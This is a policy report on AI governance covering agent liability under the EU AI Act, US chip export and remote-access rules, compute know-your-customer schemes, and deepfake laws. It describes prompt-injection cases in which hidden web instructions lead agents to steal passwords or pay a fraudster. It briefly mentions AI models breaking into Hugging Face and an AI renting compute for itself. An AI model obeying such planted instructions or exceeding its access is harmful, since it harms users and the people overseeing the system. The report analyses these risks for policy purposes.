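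Developers still have an important role, because some faults are easiest to correct in the model. In one case, attackers hid instructions on a website and got Google's Antigravity agent to steal passwords and code. A developer can train a model to ignore such instructions. An integrator can also keep passwords out of the agent's reach, which protects them even when the training fails.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for requiring little of deployers, who may have the most control over an agent in use. They count only monitoring and logging as deployer duties that help an agent perform properly. This slightly understates the Act's requirements, since deployers must also assign competent human overseers, who should help too. A bigger weakness is that these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents may not qualify.

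Classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, which is hard to determine when an agent can do almost anything. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested that such uses were feasible.

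### An example: a purchasing agent

Suppose a Polish furniture maker uses an AI agent to find suppliers, compare prices, place orders and pay. A software company in Berlin built the agent on an American developer's model. The agent reads a fake supplier's website, follows instructions hidden in the page and sends €40,000 to a fraudster.

| Actor | How it could have helped prevent the loss | Its duties under the EU AI Act |
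|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist hidden instructions and tell integrators how often it fails | Document the model's abilities and limits; also test for and reduce systemic risks if the model is one of the most capable |
| Integrator | Make the agent wait for approval before paying a new account | Ensure that people who deal directly with the agent know it is AI; support its own staff's understanding of AI |
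| Deployer (the furniture maker) | Set a low spending limit and have someone check unusual orders | Support its staff's understanding of AI |

Buying timber is not one of the Act's eight areas, so neither the integrator nor the furniture maker has high-risk duties. That may be acceptable here, because the furniture maker loses its own money when the agent makes a mistake and so has good reason to be careful. The case for a legal duty is stronger when an agent's mistakes harm other people, for example if it places many orders with small suppliers and then cancels them.

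The answer changes if the furniture maker also uses the agent to choose freelance designers. The Act's employment category includes access to self-employment, so the agent would probably be high-risk from December 2027. The integrator would then have to manage the agent's risks and supply instructions, and the furniture maker would have to oversee the agent, keep logs and inform the designers. If the integrator had ruled out this use, the furniture maker might become the provider. Colorado's law would not apply to the choice of freelancers, because it covers only work that could make someone an employee.

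Effective oversight needs both companies. If the agent places 400 orders a week and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 20 hours. If it paused only for new suppliers and large payments, and these made up 5% of orders, checking would take one hour. The integrator has to build the pause, and the furniture maker has to choose the limits and provide someone to check the paused orders.

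Both also need a record of the pages the agent read, the tools it used and the payments it made. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute. Reed and colleagues note that a model's explanation of a decision can be plausible without necessarily reflecting how the model reached it.

### Marketplaces, payment firms and suppliers

The fraudster in this example needed an account to receive the money. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs materials, and an AI agent that needs a parcel moved must find a person or a machine to do it. Marketplaces, payment firms, gig-work sites and laboratory suppliers can therefore stop some harm without knowing which model is involved.

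Laws against money laundering already require banks to verify who their customers are, a process known as know-your-customer checks. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online marketplaces to collect the names, contact details and payment accounts of businesses that sell to consumers, but this identifies only the sellers. A buyer, or an agent acting for one, may need only an email address and a payment card.

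Suspicious-order reports cover customers who may be who they say they are but whose purchases make no sense. Under EU law on chemicals that can be used to make explosives, sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours. Warning signs include unusual quantities and a buyer who cannot explain what the product is for. Lawmakers could require the same kind of report for more biological materials and laboratory equipment.

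Many of these reports can be false alarms. In an invented example, a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous. Its screening catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless orders, so staff would have to check about 1,000 harmless orders to find the nine dangerous ones. An offender could also split an order among five suppliers so that none of them noticed anything odd. Pooling reports would reveal some of these split orders but would also give the authorities more information about innocent customers.

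Gig-work sites have less information to help them spot misuse. An agent could hire one person to collect a package and another to post it, and neither errand would look suspicious. The law could require these sites to identify whoever is behind the agent, keep records of linked jobs and tell workers when their client is an AI system, so that they could ask more questions or refuse the job.

An identifier for agents would help all these businesses. It could be a digital certificate that names the company responsible for the agent and states the agent's limits, such as a maximum payment of €5,000. A supplier's software would check the certificate before accepting an order, and the issuer could cancel the certificate if the agent misbehaved. In October 2025, Visa introduced a system that lets approved agents identify themselves to online shops.

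Dishonest users can run an agent without an identifier and have it pose as a person. A shop could refuse all unidentified customers, but then everyone would have to prove who they were even to buy socks. Requiring identification only for dangerous goods and large payments makes more sense. A permanent identifier would also let shops combine records of everything a person's agent bought. To prevent this, the issuer could give the agent a different code for each shop and reveal the owner's name only when the law required it.

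Checks by payment firms can also harm innocent people. Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention and controls on money laundering, partly because explanations could help criminals avoid detection. So if a fraud filter wrongly blocks a customer's payment, the customer has no right to an explanation under that law.

### Small firms, overlapping rules and compliance

Many deployers are small. Colorado's October draft would require them to name the sources of the personal data they used, including sources further up a vendor's supply chain. Crenshaw argues that this is impractical and that categories such as "public records" should be enough. But someone who has lost a flat because a court record confused two people with the same name needs to know which court to contact. A better way to help small landlords would be to make the vendor trace the data once for all its customers.

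Different authorities can also make conflicting demands. In October, technology, banking and other business groups told Colorado's attorney general that the draft rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a proposed policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned that companies could be deceiving consumers if they altered a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. The replacement law should reduce this conflict, because a company can give notices and explanations without changing what its model produces.

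There is little evidence so far on whether deployers will comply, because the main EU and Colorado duties have not started. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week, to supervise every covered employer, landlord and lender in the state. The attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw. Until 2030, the office must usually give businesses 60 days to correct a fixable violation. From January 2028 it must publish yearly figures on its enforcement actions and on how many businesses missed that deadline, but these will not include businesses whose violations go unnoticed.

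## How can access to chips and cloud computing be controlled?

Few companies make AI chips, so the US government can keep track of them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that hardware is the easiest ingredient of AI to control. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset, a training method or a model's weights can make another at almost no cost. Officials can also count chips, measure their speed and find large groups of them, partly because they use so much power. By the paper's estimate, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting the cooling.

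Because a few firms, such as Nvidia and ASML, dominate the hardware market, regulating them can affect almost every leading developer. But finding a data centre does not reveal what its customers are doing, and most large data centres are also used for work unrelated to AI.

Rules can cover who buys chips, who rents them, and what the chips can do. The table shows where US rules stood in early December 2026.

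| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Keep advanced chips from certain countries and companies | Law |
| Licences for remote access | Stop the same companies from renting large numbers of chips abroad | Law since November 19, 2026 |
| General customer checks by compute providers | Establish who rents large amounts of computing power | Rule proposed in 2024, unfinished |
| Federal reports on large training runs | Tell officials who is training the largest models | In force from 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
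| Location checks | Show whether a chip has left its approved location | Bill in Congress |
| Chip registry, and limits built into chips | Trace chips, or restrict what their owners can do with them | Research proposals |

### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The requirement also covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because their production depends on American technology. Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any other country, and the Bureau reminded them of this in May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026).

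The rules compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so the TPP is the same.

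For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy covers Nvidia's H200 and any other chip with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. President Trump had announced that the government would take a 25% fee on the sales.

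The notice in the Federal Register requires the exporter to certify that American customers have enough supply and that the chips undergo independent testing in the United States. The buyer must show that it has adequate security, which includes checking its own customers and guarding against unauthorised remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

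These conditions still allow exports to China of up to half the volume sold in the United States. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, estimates that limit at about 890,000 chips. By comparison, Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of roughly 390,000 H200s in 2026. If a single developer put a tenth of the 890,000 chips in one cluster and used 40% of their theoretical speed, it could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about a month.

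### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100 chips could legally rent thousands of them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had used foreign data centres in this way, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

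The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap on November 19. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.)

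A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Several of these terms have a special meaning, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out in most detail:

- **Knowledge:** under US export law generally, this includes being aware of a high probability. A supplier that deliberately avoids asking who the customers are can still have knowledge.
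- **Significant computing power:** more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across linked data centres.
- **Linked data centres:** sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.
- **Company from a listed country:** one with its headquarters there, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese.

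The duty to get a licence continues after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer. Foreign manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into their own servers, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster also note that the Bureau made "contestable" statements about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. This puts companies that relied on its advice from 2009 in an uncomfortable position.

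At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Together they can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, though training software seldom keeps every chip fully busy. At 40% of that speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second, they would take just over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time.

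The following examples show how the new rule fits with the older ones, assuming that the supplier knows who the customer is.

| Transaction | US licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dealer sells one H100 to a Beijing company's subsidiary in France | Yes | The buyer has a Chinese parent |
| A French data centre rents 1,000 H100s to that subsidiary | Yes | 15.8 million TPP is above the threshold |
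| The data centre rents it 500 H100s instead | No | 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
| The data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop, only for recommending products | No | Commercial recommender systems are exempt |
| A Malaysian cloud company imports 100 H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of five countries with a new licence duty |
| An American cloud company sends 100 H100s to its own site in Malaysia for the same customers | No | American companies are exempt from that duty if the exporter files reports |

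The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that the exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports. The Commerce Department can add other countries, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions.

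The exemption gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local ones. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis of an earlier rule by the think tank CSIS, projected that Malaysia would have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. Under the new rule, a Malaysian company has to wait for a licence, while a nearby American competitor doesn't. The exemption is still defensible because the US government can punish American companies more easily. A fairer version would also exempt foreign companies that let inspectors count their chips.

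Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design advanced chips themselves and have a foreign factory make them.

One weakness of the threshold is that it measures computing speed rather than the total amount of computing. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for three years and perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations without the data centre needing a licence. If it rented 2,000 for a single day, the data centre would need a licence, even though the company would perform fewer than 10^23 operations. The Bureau could reply that speed is easier to check when the parties sign a contract, and that a model that takes three years to train will be out of date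 by the time it is finished.

A company could also rent 700 chips at each of five unconnected data centres. Training one model across all five would probably require connections that make them count as linked. But each site could run a finished model for its own users without those connections, so the company could use 3,500 chips to answer questions without a licence.

### Customer checks by compute providers

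The remote-access rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not clearly apply to chips that never leave the United States. It also does not help identify dangerous customers from friendly countries. A general know-your-customer check could cover chips that stay in the United States and help identify these customers.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers check anyone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would verify the company's registration, directors and real owners, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report high-risk customers, such as those whose funding had no clear source, to the government. It would also watch for use that did not match the stated purpose.

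Cloud providers already have most of the data they need to apply a computing threshold, because they charge for each chip by the hour. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the total is about 10^24 operations. The provider can estimate this from the bill without looking at the customer's code or data.

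The Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report foreigners' large training runs, but it has not finalized the rules. The remote-access rule now requires some of the same work. Data centres must investigate whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. They do not have to ask whether a customer from elsewhere intends to do something dangerous.

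A customer could try to stay below a general threshold by dividing a job between providers, either at once or in sequence. For example, a developer could train a model with one provider for a month, then copy the weights to a second provider and continue there under another company's name. Each provider would see only a modest order. Providers could detect this by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Sending the records to a government office would avoid that problem but create a valuable target for spies.

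Cloud providers also find it hard to verify what a customer is doing. Training a model and running one for millions of users can both keep thousands of chips busy, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which means they cannot see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips connected, because training usually needs faster links between them. This can show that a customer is probably training a model, but not whether the model is for medicine or weapons.

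Banking offers some evidence of what a reporting scheme for compute providers might cost and whether they would comply. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. A scheme for computing would cost far less if it covered only very large customers, as Egan and Heim propose. However, they suggested starting at the compute used for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and many more developers now reach that level. American banks also largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Compute providers could likewise ignore a reporting duty if nobody enforced it.

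The United States keeps more control over computing power that Chinese companies rent than over the same amount sold to them as chips. A compute provider that checks its customers can cut one off at any time, but once a chip has been exported to China under licence, the US government can neither recall it nor see what it does. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the policy of 2026, which lets officials approve the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China but requires a licence to rent out about 760 of them abroad.

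### Reports on large training runs

A compute provider could also report large training runs, which would let regulators check what developers tell them. The executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 required developers to notify the federal government of the largest runs, and companies to report the location and power of large computing clusters. The EU and several states now require reports from developers, but not from the companies that rent them chips. If a developer told the EU's AI Office that it had used 8 × 10^24 operations, the office would have to rely on the developer's records or demand other records during an investigation.

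Sastry and colleagues add that investigators who traced an attack to a particular model could ask a provider that knows its customers to shut the model down and identify who was running it. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself. Checking that every customer is a real person or company would make this harder, unless the system used a stolen identity.

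Such reports would reveal commercial secrets, including how much a company was investing in its next model. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing and consumer hardware out of any scheme. They also warn that control over computing gives governments and large companies a new form of power. Such control carries the same danger of political favouritism as the federal review of new models.

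### Location checks and other functions built into chips

Export officials currently rely on documents and occasional inspections to track where chips go. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). In early December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, the Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

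One way to check a chip's location is to time its responses to a server in a known place. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that only that chip holds and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow response proves less, because the network may be congested.

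A smuggler could disconnect the chip, so the law would have to treat a failure to respond as a reason to inspect. It might take months to establish that a chip was missing, and the location check would not recover it. Location checks also would not prevent remote access, since a chip in Malaysia passes even when everyone using it is in Beijing. They therefore address a different form of evasion from the November rule.

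A registry of advanced chips would be a simpler way to help inspectors. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would record each transfer. If the registry listed 10,000 chips at a data centre and inspectors found 6,000, the owner would have to explain the difference. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry, which would work best if it started at the factories, where few companies are involved.

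Some proposals would have chips enforce rules themselves. A chip might communicate at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, so that buyers could use it for ordinary work but not combine thousands into a training cluster. It might need a digital licence that a regulator renewed at intervals, and slow down or stop if the licence expired. In the most drastic version, a large training run could begin only after several parties approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

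Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly speculative. A remote off-switch would be an attractive target for hackers, who could use it to disable the computers of legitimate users such as hospitals. Foreign customers might also refuse to buy chips that the US government could turn off. Location checks have fewer of these problems because they report where a chip is without giving anyone the power to disable it.

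### Smuggling and the effect on Chinese developers

Grunewald and Fist, in the CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This wide range shows how little the authorities know about the trade. According to SemiAnalysis, smugglers before 2025 usually bought chips in an unrestricted country and re-exported them. SemiAnalysis also found H100s openly available from Chinese cloud companies. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

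Prosecutors have caught some smugglers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone.

Legal sales may add more to China's chip supply than smuggling does. Before 2025, American companies lawfully shipped China over a million chips designed to fall just within export limits, according to SemiAnalysis. The 890,000 chips that the January 2026 policy could allow are more than six times the median estimate of a year's smuggling. If the US government approved sales on that scale, better enforcement against smuggling would have a limited effect on China's total supply.

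Chinese developers' statements suggest that the controls slow them down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. In November 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in the Business Times, cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Companies that want the rules relaxed have a reason to exaggerate the harm, but admitting a delay could worry their investors and customers.

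The controls have not kept Chinese developers from producing strong models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. It is hard to say how much better K3 would have been with unrestricted chips, because Moonshot also rented hardware abroad and, according to the White House, distilled an American model. The remote-access rule should provide clearer evidence if officials refuse most licences. If Moonshot and its competitors keep up their pace through 2027 without chips rented abroad, the case for the rule will be much weaker.

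### Efficiency, substitutes and harmless uses

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a reliable choke point, because developers can improve models by using better algorithms and designs. DeepSeek, for example, released a competitive model at a much lower price than American companies charged. This is a good argument against expecting export controls to stop a determined country, but a weaker one against using them to preserve a lead, since a company with ten times as many chips can apply the same improvements on a larger scale. The advantage shrinks only if extra computing power brings diminishing returns, or if the improvements remain secret.

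Efficiency is a more serious problem for safety rules that aim to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands. As methods improve, the same ability requires fewer chips, and eventually it will require only a cluster too small for anyone to notice. Sastry and colleagues also note that some specialised models are dangerous even though they never needed much computing power. Egan and Heim give the example of models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

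Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A customer just below the November threshold could run about a hundred copies of the open-weight model Beam at once, each on seven chips. That would be ample for a criminal group, though it would be a modest service for a large company.

Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's products have to buy from domestic suppliers, whose revenue pays for better chips. CSIS warned that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule formally repealed, could speed the growth of separate Chinese AI hardware and software. Egan and Heim made a similar argument against a complete ban on cloud access.

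Selling H200s to China might keep customers there loyal to Nvidia, but it immediately gives Chinese developers more computing power. The estimate of 390,000 domestic chips in 2026 suggests that China could not quickly replace sales of more than twice that number. This tradeoff will change as China's factories improve, which is why Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing which technologies are controlled. Restrictions on chipmaking machines may work for longer than restrictions on chips, since ASML's most advanced machines took decades to develop.

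The hardest objection to answer is that the same chips can be put to good or bad uses. IAPS concludes that the United States cannot feasibly control how H200s are used in China or keep them from the military. The rule's exemption for recommender systems raises the same difficulty in other countries. ByteDance recommends videos to a very large audience and also develops language models, so it could rent 5,000 chips to rank videos and use some of them at night to train a model. The data centre's operator might notice a change in network traffic, but would need a reason to look and some technical knowledge to interpret it.

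Licences can also block harmless work. A university hospital in Indonesia that wants chips for analysing scans now needs American permission, unless it rents them from an exempt company or someone else who already has them. Chatham House proposes combining hardware controls with checks on who uses advanced models and on what scale, so that an offender has to get around several obstacles. Officials could then rely less on refusing chips to whole countries, but they would still not know what many customers intended, at least until one of them did something harmful.

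## When should the law target harmful conduct instead of the technology?

Conduct rules forbid an act rather than a tool, so they don't restrict people who use the same chips and models harmlessly. The three kinds of conduct rule bind different people.

| Kind of rule | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| General offence | Tricking someone into sending money, with a cloned voice or a forged letter | Anyone |
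| Offence written for AI | Publishing a realistic fake nude of a real person without consent | Anyone who publishes it; some laws add duties for platforms |
| Prohibited use | Using software to infer employees' emotions at work | Companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them |

General offences such as fraud and hacking apply whatever tool the offender uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million under a rule against disguising a caller's number, which would also have applied if a human had imitated Biden's voice. A jury later acquitted the consultant of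 criminal charges.

These offences usually require intent, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent does something nobody planned. The main US hacking statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Published accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models do not suggest that anyone at OpenAI intended it. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, so they might be unable to charge anyone with the offence.

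Legislators write AI-specific offences where older law leaves a gap. A law against leaking private photographs may not cover fake ones, and defamation law may not help if the publisher admits the image is fake. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all US states have laws against sexual deepfakes made without consent, and that over half restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it.

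### The EU's prohibited uses

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. In simplified form, the bans in force since February 2025 cover:

- manipulating people, or exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
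- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions

The bans added in December 2026 concern AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

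Most of these bans cover selling a system for the forbidden purpose as well as using it. The ban on live facial recognition covers only use, so a company may still sell the software. People acting in a purely personal capacity are not deployers under the Act, so ordinary criminal law applies to them instead. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum percentage for providers of general-purpose models is 3%.

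Context often determines whether a use is illegal. A call centre may use software that detects anger in customers' voices, but it generally may not use the same software on its staff. A rule on the underlying model could not make that distinction.

### The case for punishing conduct

Advocates of conduct rules argue that the person who decides to publish a deepfake can prevent the harm most easily, by not publishing it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that punishing this person lets developers keep releasing general-purpose tools without being held responsible for every misuse. Punishment also shows the public which uses of AI are unacceptable, which matters while people are still forming habits around the technology.

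Conduct rules also avoid restricting harmless research. A laboratory that generates fake faces to train a deepfake detector harms nobody, so it needs no licence. Conduct rules also go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds, because a fraud law written before computers can cover a scam that uses a future AI model.

Developers have a commercial interest in this argument. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that xAI, which faced lawsuits over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, had sued a user over such images. The user's guilt would not settle whether xAI should have built stronger safeguards. Conduct rules can punish the user, but a developer has little reason to make misuse harder unless another rule gives it one.

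### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act forbids

The main American example of an offence written for AI is the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone online without consent, whether the images are real or fake. For a fake image of an adult, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online
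- the person in it is identifiable and did not consent to publication
- a reasonable viewer could not distinguish it from a real image
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant intended harm, or the publication caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational

The definition covers AI, other software and "any other computer-generated or technological means", so prosecutors don't have to prove which tool made the image. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication. Exceptions include police work, medical purposes and good-faith reports of unlawful content.

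The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is a minor, prosecutors must prove that the offender intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. Threatening to publish a fake can bring up to 18 months in prison if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. The court must also order the offender to compensate the victim and to forfeit any personal property used in the crime, such as a computer.

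Someone who makes a fake but neither publishes it nor threatens to does not commit this offence. A company does not commit it merely by selling the software. The Act therefore does not cover this earlier stage, which the EU's new ban and some state laws try to address.

### The duty to remove images within 48 hours

The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images. The criminal offence applied from May 19, 2025, but platforms had another year to prepare. The requirement covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

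A victim must send a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that it was published without consent, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A cropped or recoloured version may not count as identical, so the victim might have to report it separately.

The removal duty is wider than the offence. A request does not have to show that the image caused harm or that it is not a matter of public concern. A politician could demand the removal of a genuine photograph central to a scandal, even if the person who posted it had committed no crime. The Act protects a platform from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but it sets no penalty for a false request and requires no appeal for the poster. Cole (2026) notes in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts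 Man Behind Bars* that free-speech advocates fear misuse and censorship for reasons like these.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty, including against nonprofit organisations. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 could face up to about $53 million in penalties. Curl and Rozenshtein say the Act lets victims sue offenders, but its text contains no such right. The campaign group NCOSE supports a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would create one (NCOSE, *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*).

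### What enforcement has produced

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. If one developer had blocked him, he could have switched to another's tool, and the offence would still have applied.

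In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years, far above the Act's maximum for a single offence, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The case is therefore poor evidence of what the new offence achieves alone. Strahler was also comparatively easy to identify because he had bombarded a woman and her mother with calls and texts. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts warn that such prosecutions are becoming harder.

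By mid-June the Justice Department had announced one more criminal case and seized two website addresses, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). The sites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, had allegedly published thousands of fake nude images and videos of women, many of them famous. SC Media reports that American officials worked with police in France and Italy. To get the warrant, they only had to show a judge probable cause to believe the sites were being used for crimes under the Act, according to the Justice Department. They could seize the addresses without first convicting the operators, partly because an American company runs the registry for .com addresses. An operator who kept the images could still publish them at an address registered elsewhere.

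The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, after writing to 15 large technology companies about it, and opened a website for complaints. It then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, that they appeared to lack the required removal process. It is debatable whether a tool that returns an image privately to one customer counts as a platform under the Act. Even if it does, the company could comply by accepting and acting on removal requests while continuing to sell the tool.

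In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints about platforms that had missed the deadline. The agency does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine under the Act. Platforms may be complying, investigations may be under way, or the agency may be short of staff. Before enforcement began, CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* reported experts' doubts about the agency's resources and priorities. Figures on how many requests platforms receive, and how many they meet on time, would help to tell these explanations apart.

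### Does the threat of punishment deter people?

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, is the main source for the view that certainty deters more than severity. Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught matters most and that making long sentences longer adds little. Most of the research concerns offences such as theft and violence, so it should be applied to deepfakes with some caution. But someone who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to care whether the maximum sentence is two years or four.

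Suppose an offender has a 1% chance of being caught and would then serve two years (both figures are invented). The average punishment per offence is about seven days. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of being caught raises it to about 15 days. Nagin's conclusion implies that doubling the chance of being caught would deter more people than doubling the sentence.

For AI offences, this favours spending on investigators and image tracing over raising maximum sentences. Records kept by hosted services can help. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after the social network X reported them, according to Techdirt. Someone who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer leaves no such record with a developer, so police may have to wait until that person publishes something.

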